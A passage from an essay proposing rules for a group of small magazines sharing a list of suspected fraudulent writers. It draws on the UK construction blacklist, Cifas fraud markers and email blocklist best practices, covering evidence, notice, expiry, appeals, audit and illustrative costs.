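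ICO's *Construction employment deny list* quotes two entries, "ex-shop steward, definite problem" and "Irish ex-army, bad egg", neither of which describes anything the person did. The files also covered friendships and relationships, and named lawyers, academics and journalists who had helped workers or written about the industry, according to Eurofound's *Trades Union Congress supports action*. Global Construction Review's *UK's blacklisted construction workers win 8m* reports that police, security services and union officials had supplied information, and that as many as 40,000 names may have passed through the system.

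The people in the files could not object because they didn't know the files existed. The regulator exposed the list in 2009, but The Construction Index's *Information Commissioner reaches out to blacklist victims* (2013) reported that more than four years later most of those named still did not know. In November 2013 the regulator sent letters to 1,200 of them, using addresses from the government's benefits department.

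*Blacklisted workers win compensation and apology from construction companies*, by Leigh Day, a law firm that represented some of the workers, reports a total settlement of around £75 million for 771 people. Individual amounts ranged from £10,000 to £200,000. About three-quarters of the 3,213 people named on the list made no successful claim. The companies that had used the list paid the compensation, so every member of a sharing group has good reason to care how the others behave.

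### Members, criteria and evidence

Cifas members must file their own cases to benefit from other members' data. This rule would be a mistake in a group of small magazines, because an editor who had caught nobody would feel pressure to find somebody. The group should instead require each member to say what it did about any match. It should accept reports only from members, and only about their own dealings with the person reported, because nobody could question the police officers and union officials who supplied information for Kerr's files.

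The group then needs to publish its criteria. Lewis and Sergeant write that entries outside those criteria "MUST NOT be added". They want the criteria on a separate page where non-technicians can find them. List operators need to explain what they are trying to catch, but can keep the exact method private.

A magazine group could adapt Cifas's four conditions for listing someone. The person would need to have deceived an editor to gain something. The editor would need to have asked them about it and have two different kinds of evidence, at least one of which does not depend on how the writing sounds. The magazine would also need to have refused or ended the work because of the deception. The refusal adds no evidence, but an editor who still wants to publish someone should not warn others about them.

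The reporting magazine should keep the evidence and be able to produce it on request, as Cifas requires of its members. An editor from another magazine should inspect it before anyone else sees the entry. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3378049*, Tesco's bank removed a marker as soon as the man complained, because it agreed it had lacked conclusive evidence. A second person checking the evidence at the start might have prevented the marker.

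The group should also prepare for faults that affect many entries at once. Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to "be prepared to mass purge dubious entries" when a data source turns out to be faulty, and to tell users what happened. For example, if a detector's maker admits that one version gave wrong results, the group should delete every entry that relied on it before asking the reporting magazines what other evidence they have.

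### Telling the person

Cifas members give general notice in their terms that they may share records of fraud risk. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5623832*, an investigator concluded that Halifax did not have to write to the customer when it filed a case about her. She says she discovered her marker later.

In the Tesco case, the bank filed the marker in January 2020, but the man didn't find out until that December, when he learned that he would lose his credit card, failed to get a corporate card and had trouble with a security check at work. Tesco offered him £500. An email to him in January would have cost almost nothing and would probably have ended the matter then.

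A sharing group should email the person named in an entry before other members can see it. The email should explain what the editor observed, which criterion applies, who will have access to the entry, when it expires and how to reply.

Many fraud teams would object that telling suspects whether and why they are listed helps them adapt. A fraudster who learns that an invoice gave a persona away will make the names match next time. One who can ask whether a persona is listed can test ten and abandon those the group has found. Lewis and Sergeant partly agree. They warn that abusers may be able to "game" a policy that is too explicit, and they let list operators hide the location of spam traps, addresses that exist only to catch spammers.

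But the operator already knows most of what the email contains, because they sent the invoice and the editor has usually asked them about it. An operator whose pitches stop selling will abandon the name anyway, so secrecy mainly hides the accusation from honest people, who have no other way to learn of it.

Some of the changes operators make in response would also be difficult. An operator who learns that magazines compare payment accounts needs a new account, with its own identity check, for each persona. Notices would help the group if they pushed operators into that extra work.

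Editors can also tell a writer what the accusation is without revealing how they uncovered it. The writer has to know that a former employer denied knowing them, because they may be able to prove otherwise, but they don't need to know that a repeated typing error made the editor suspicious. To stop operators from checking whether their personas are listed, the group can answer questions about an entry only through the contact details in that entry, or after the person asking proves that the name is theirs.

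The objection to notifying a listed person is strongest when another magazine is about to pay the same operator, because a notice could prompt them to collect quickly and disappear. The group can then delay the notice for a short, fixed period if a second editor agrees and writes down the reason. When that period ends, the group should either tell the person or delete the entry. Data protection law may require notice sooner.

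### Expiry

Lewis and Sergeant say entries "SHOULD be considered temporary and should expire on their own" unless the reasons for them still exist. They found that entries on some automated lists were more likely to be wrong the longer it had been since the last sighting. They also want someone to review manual entries from time to time, which applies to any list of people.

Cifas typically keeps a marker for six years. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5951161*, a man asked for early removal of his marker because of its effect on him and his family. The ombudsman thought the evidence had justified the marker and was not persuaded that the lender should remove it early. But the second type of marker in another of the Service's decisions, *DRN-5682657*, lasted only 13 months, and Cifas has introduced shorter periods for some younger people who misused their accounts, often by moving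 money for criminals.

The British civil service bans staff for five years if it dismisses them for internal fraud, or finds that it would have dismissed them had they not resigned, according to the Cabinet Office's *Internal Fraud Register privacy notice*. The ban is harsher than a Cifas marker because other employers in the scheme must apply it, but it follows a formal finding.

Small magazines have less reason to keep entries for years. They lose less to each fraud, make no formal findings, and mostly deal with operators who abandon a name within months. Keeping entries for twelve months is long enough to catch someone who returns with the same payment account.

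Cifas counts the listing period from the date of the report, so when a firm files a case two years late, the person stays listed until eight years after the event. A group should instead count from an editor's last observation, and extend an entry only after a new observation.

### Removal and appeal

Lewis and Sergeant recommend that a list operator "SHOULD respond within 2 days and MUST respond within 7 days" to a request for removal, unless the operator has told the person that more discussion will not lead to removal. Once the person meets the conditions, removal should be just as quick. They advise against restricting who may ask, so a writer's agent or union should also be able to make the request.

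Two of their practical rules are easy to overlook. The operator must not use the list to filter the mailbox that receives removal requests, because that would block requests from the people listed. The list also needs more than one administrator, so that someone can still correct entries when another is on holiday.

Conditions for removal "SHOULD bear a reasonable relationship to the factors that were the cause" of the entry. If the doubt was about a name on an invoice, a marriage certificate should settle it, and the group should not demand a video call as well. The group should also let people prove their case in whatever way they can. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650*, Santander told a loan applicant that it would look into his marker only if he came to a branch with identification. He did not want to, so he went to the ombudsman. Santander eventually accepted that the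 application was genuine, and an investigator recommended that the bank remove the marker and pay him £200.

#### Removal with no questions asked

Many email blocklists remove an address as soon as somebody asks, because it will soon be listed again if it keeps sending spam. Lewis and Sergeant add that a few more or fewer entries hardly change how much spam a list catches, and that quick removal corrects mistakes before they become disputes. They also note that operators can limit how often the same person requests removal.

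If someone commits fraud once and leaves, there will be no new evidence to replace their entry after it is deleted. Each deletion also removes a much larger share of a list of 48 people than of a list of a million addresses.

Quick removal would still prevent disputes, though, and it weakens the group's protection less than it seems to. If the operator has gone for good, the deleted entry was no longer useful. If they come back under a new name and a new account, it would not have matched. The group loses protection only if the operator asks for removal and then returns with the same details, as someone with a single payment account might.

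A compromise is to hide an entry as soon as the person listed asks, then take up to seven days to decide whether to restore it. If the reporting magazine doesn't produce its evidence in that time, the group deletes the entry. A fraudulent operator can avoid at most seven days of a twelve-month listing, or about 2%, and only once per entry. An honest writer stops losing work within a day or two.

#### Who decides

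Cifas sends people who dispute a marker first to the member that filed it. This is sometimes the quickest solution, since that member holds the evidence and can remove the marker itself. But it makes the accuser the first judge, and an editor defending their own decision may not read an explanation with an open mind. A small group of magazines can instead send the dispute directly to two editors whose magazines have had no dealings with the person.

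Those editors must be able to hide an entry themselves. The Home Office, the British ministry that controls the border, took that power away from its staff when it replaced its watch list system in October 2024, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). A dedicated team had corrected mistakes in real time under the old system, but under the new one only the owner of the original data could correct them, and staff had no dedicated way to report them. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to say whose record was wrong.

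In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office gave border officers a temporary way to report mistakes more than a year later. Officers wrongly detained people for extra checks because of inaccurate records. Before a group adds its first real entry, it should test its correction process by creating a false entry about one of its own editors and having that editor try to get it removed.

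### Money, audit and closing down

List operators "MUST not charge fees or require donations for delisting", and Lewis and Sergeant recommend against using a list that does. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) calls this perhaps their most controversial advice. Lewis and Sergeant see nothing wrong with charging a list's users. Kerr's price list suggests that this can also cause problems, because a fee for each check gives the operator a reason to want more checks and more names. Equal yearly payments from each member avoid this.

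Members may also have conflicts of interest. Two magazines may compete for the same writers, or an editor may have quarrelled with a freelancer over money. Editors should declare any past dealings with a person before inspecting evidence or hearing an appeal about that person.

Lewis and Sergeant want an audit trail for every entry, preferably a public one with sensitive details removed. A public trail of named suspects would defeat the purpose of a private list, so an outsider should inspect the trail instead. Cifas must allow the data protection regulator to inspect its data sharing with public authorities, and the regulator audited it in 2014, according to Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment*. A group of magazines could ask a retired editor or a journalism lecturer to inspect a random sample of entries each year. If five of 48 entries lacked proper evidence,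 a random sample of twelve would have about a 78% chance of including at least one of them.

Some email blocklists that shut down badly blocked everybody's mail. Lewis and Sergeant therefore require operators to warn users before closing a list, recommend at least a month's notice, and say that a closing list "MUST NOT list the entire Internet". They also advise keeping the list's domain name registered indefinitely, so that a stranger cannot buy it and answer queries from users who forgot to stop using the list.

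A list of people remains a risk after it closes, because the files may survive. Some of the Consulting Association's records came from an older blacklist, the Economic League, according to Designing Buildings' *Blacklisting*. A group that closes should have every member delete its copies and confirm this in writing, tell the people on the list, and refuse to pass the entries to a successor. A lawyer may advise keeping one sealed copy of the evidence for as long as somebody could still sue.

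### A charter for twelve small magazines

The figures from here on are illustrative and based on twelve magazines with no paid staff, each reporting one case every two months. The group gets 72 reports a year. The inspecting editors turn down a third, which leaves 48 new entries a year, or four a month.

| Clause | Rule | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Each magazine names one editor and a deputy, who alone may search and report; nine votes admit a new magazine | One magazine supplies more than a third of the entries |
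| Criteria | A public page explains what counts as deception and what evidence an entry needs | Editors give reasons such as "difficult" or "sounds like a bot" |
| Evidence | The reporting magazine keeps it, and an editor elsewhere inspects it before the entry opens | The inspecting editors approve everything |
| Use | A match obliges a member to check, never to refuse | Members refuse people without any check of their own |
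| Notice | The reporting editor writes to the person first; a second editor may approve a delay of up to 28 days | More than one notice in four goes out late |
| Expiry | Entries lapse twelve months after the last observed event | Members renew entries without new evidence |
| Appeal | An editor hides the entry within two days of a request; two editors from uninvolved magazines decide within seven | Nobody appeals, or every appeal fails |
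| Conflicts | Editors declare past dealings and step aside; nobody pays for removal | The same two editors keep deciding each other's cases |
| Audit | An outsider inspects twelve random entries a year and publishes a short report | The outsider cannot work out why an entry exists |
| Funding | Each magazine pays $50 a year | One magazine or sponsor pays most of the costs |
| Closing | The list ends after two years unless nine magazines vote to keep it | No member has reported an outcome for three months |

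The work would take about 21 hours a month, or an hour and three-quarters for each magazine:

| Task | Amount each month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 6 reports, one hour each | 6 |
| Inspecting evidence | 6 reports, one hour each | 6 |
| Writing to the people concerned and reading their replies | 4 entries, half an hour each | 2 |
| Deciding appeals | 1 appeal, two editors, one hour each | 2 |
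| Reporting what members did about matches | 12 magazines, a quarter of an hour each | 3 |
| Managing access, expiry and records | | 1 |
| Yearly audit, spread over the year | 12 entries, one hour each | 1 |

These hours exclude any investigation a magazine does for its own purposes. If members send more than ten reports in a month, the group should stop accepting new ones until it has inspected the ones already received. Editors can still write privately to a colleague who may be about to pay an impostor.

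Each year the group should publish figures like these, without names:

- It received 72 reports, added 48 entries and turned down 24.
- Editors sent 43 notices before sharing and delayed five, the longest by 21 days.
- Twelve people asked for removal. The group deleted one entry because the person had a good explanation and another because the magazine could not produce its evidence.
- The slowest decision took six days.
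- On December 31 the list had 46 entries.
- Members found 14 matches. They confirmed six with their own evidence, explained one, left four unresolved and did not check three.
- Members spent 252 hours and $600.

A group that adds 48 entries a year and has deleted none as mistaken after three years should suspect that its notices aren't arriving or that people don't trust the appeal process. In the earlier example of a magazine that investigated its flags before sharing them, about one warning in 37 named an honest person. At that rate, the group would list one or two honest people a year, and the chance of listing none in three years would be only about 2%.

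Members can also use the figures to judge whether the list is worth keeping. The six confirmed matches took 252 hours of work, or 42 hours each. If the magazines' own checks would have caught 80% of those impostors anyway, the list stopped only about one more, which took over 200 hours. Matches are rare because most operators change names between magazines.

With results like these, twelve magazines should probably stop maintaining the list and message one another directly. It would be worth keeping if retracting a published fake took them hundreds of hours, or if the same payment accounts kept appearing at several magazines.
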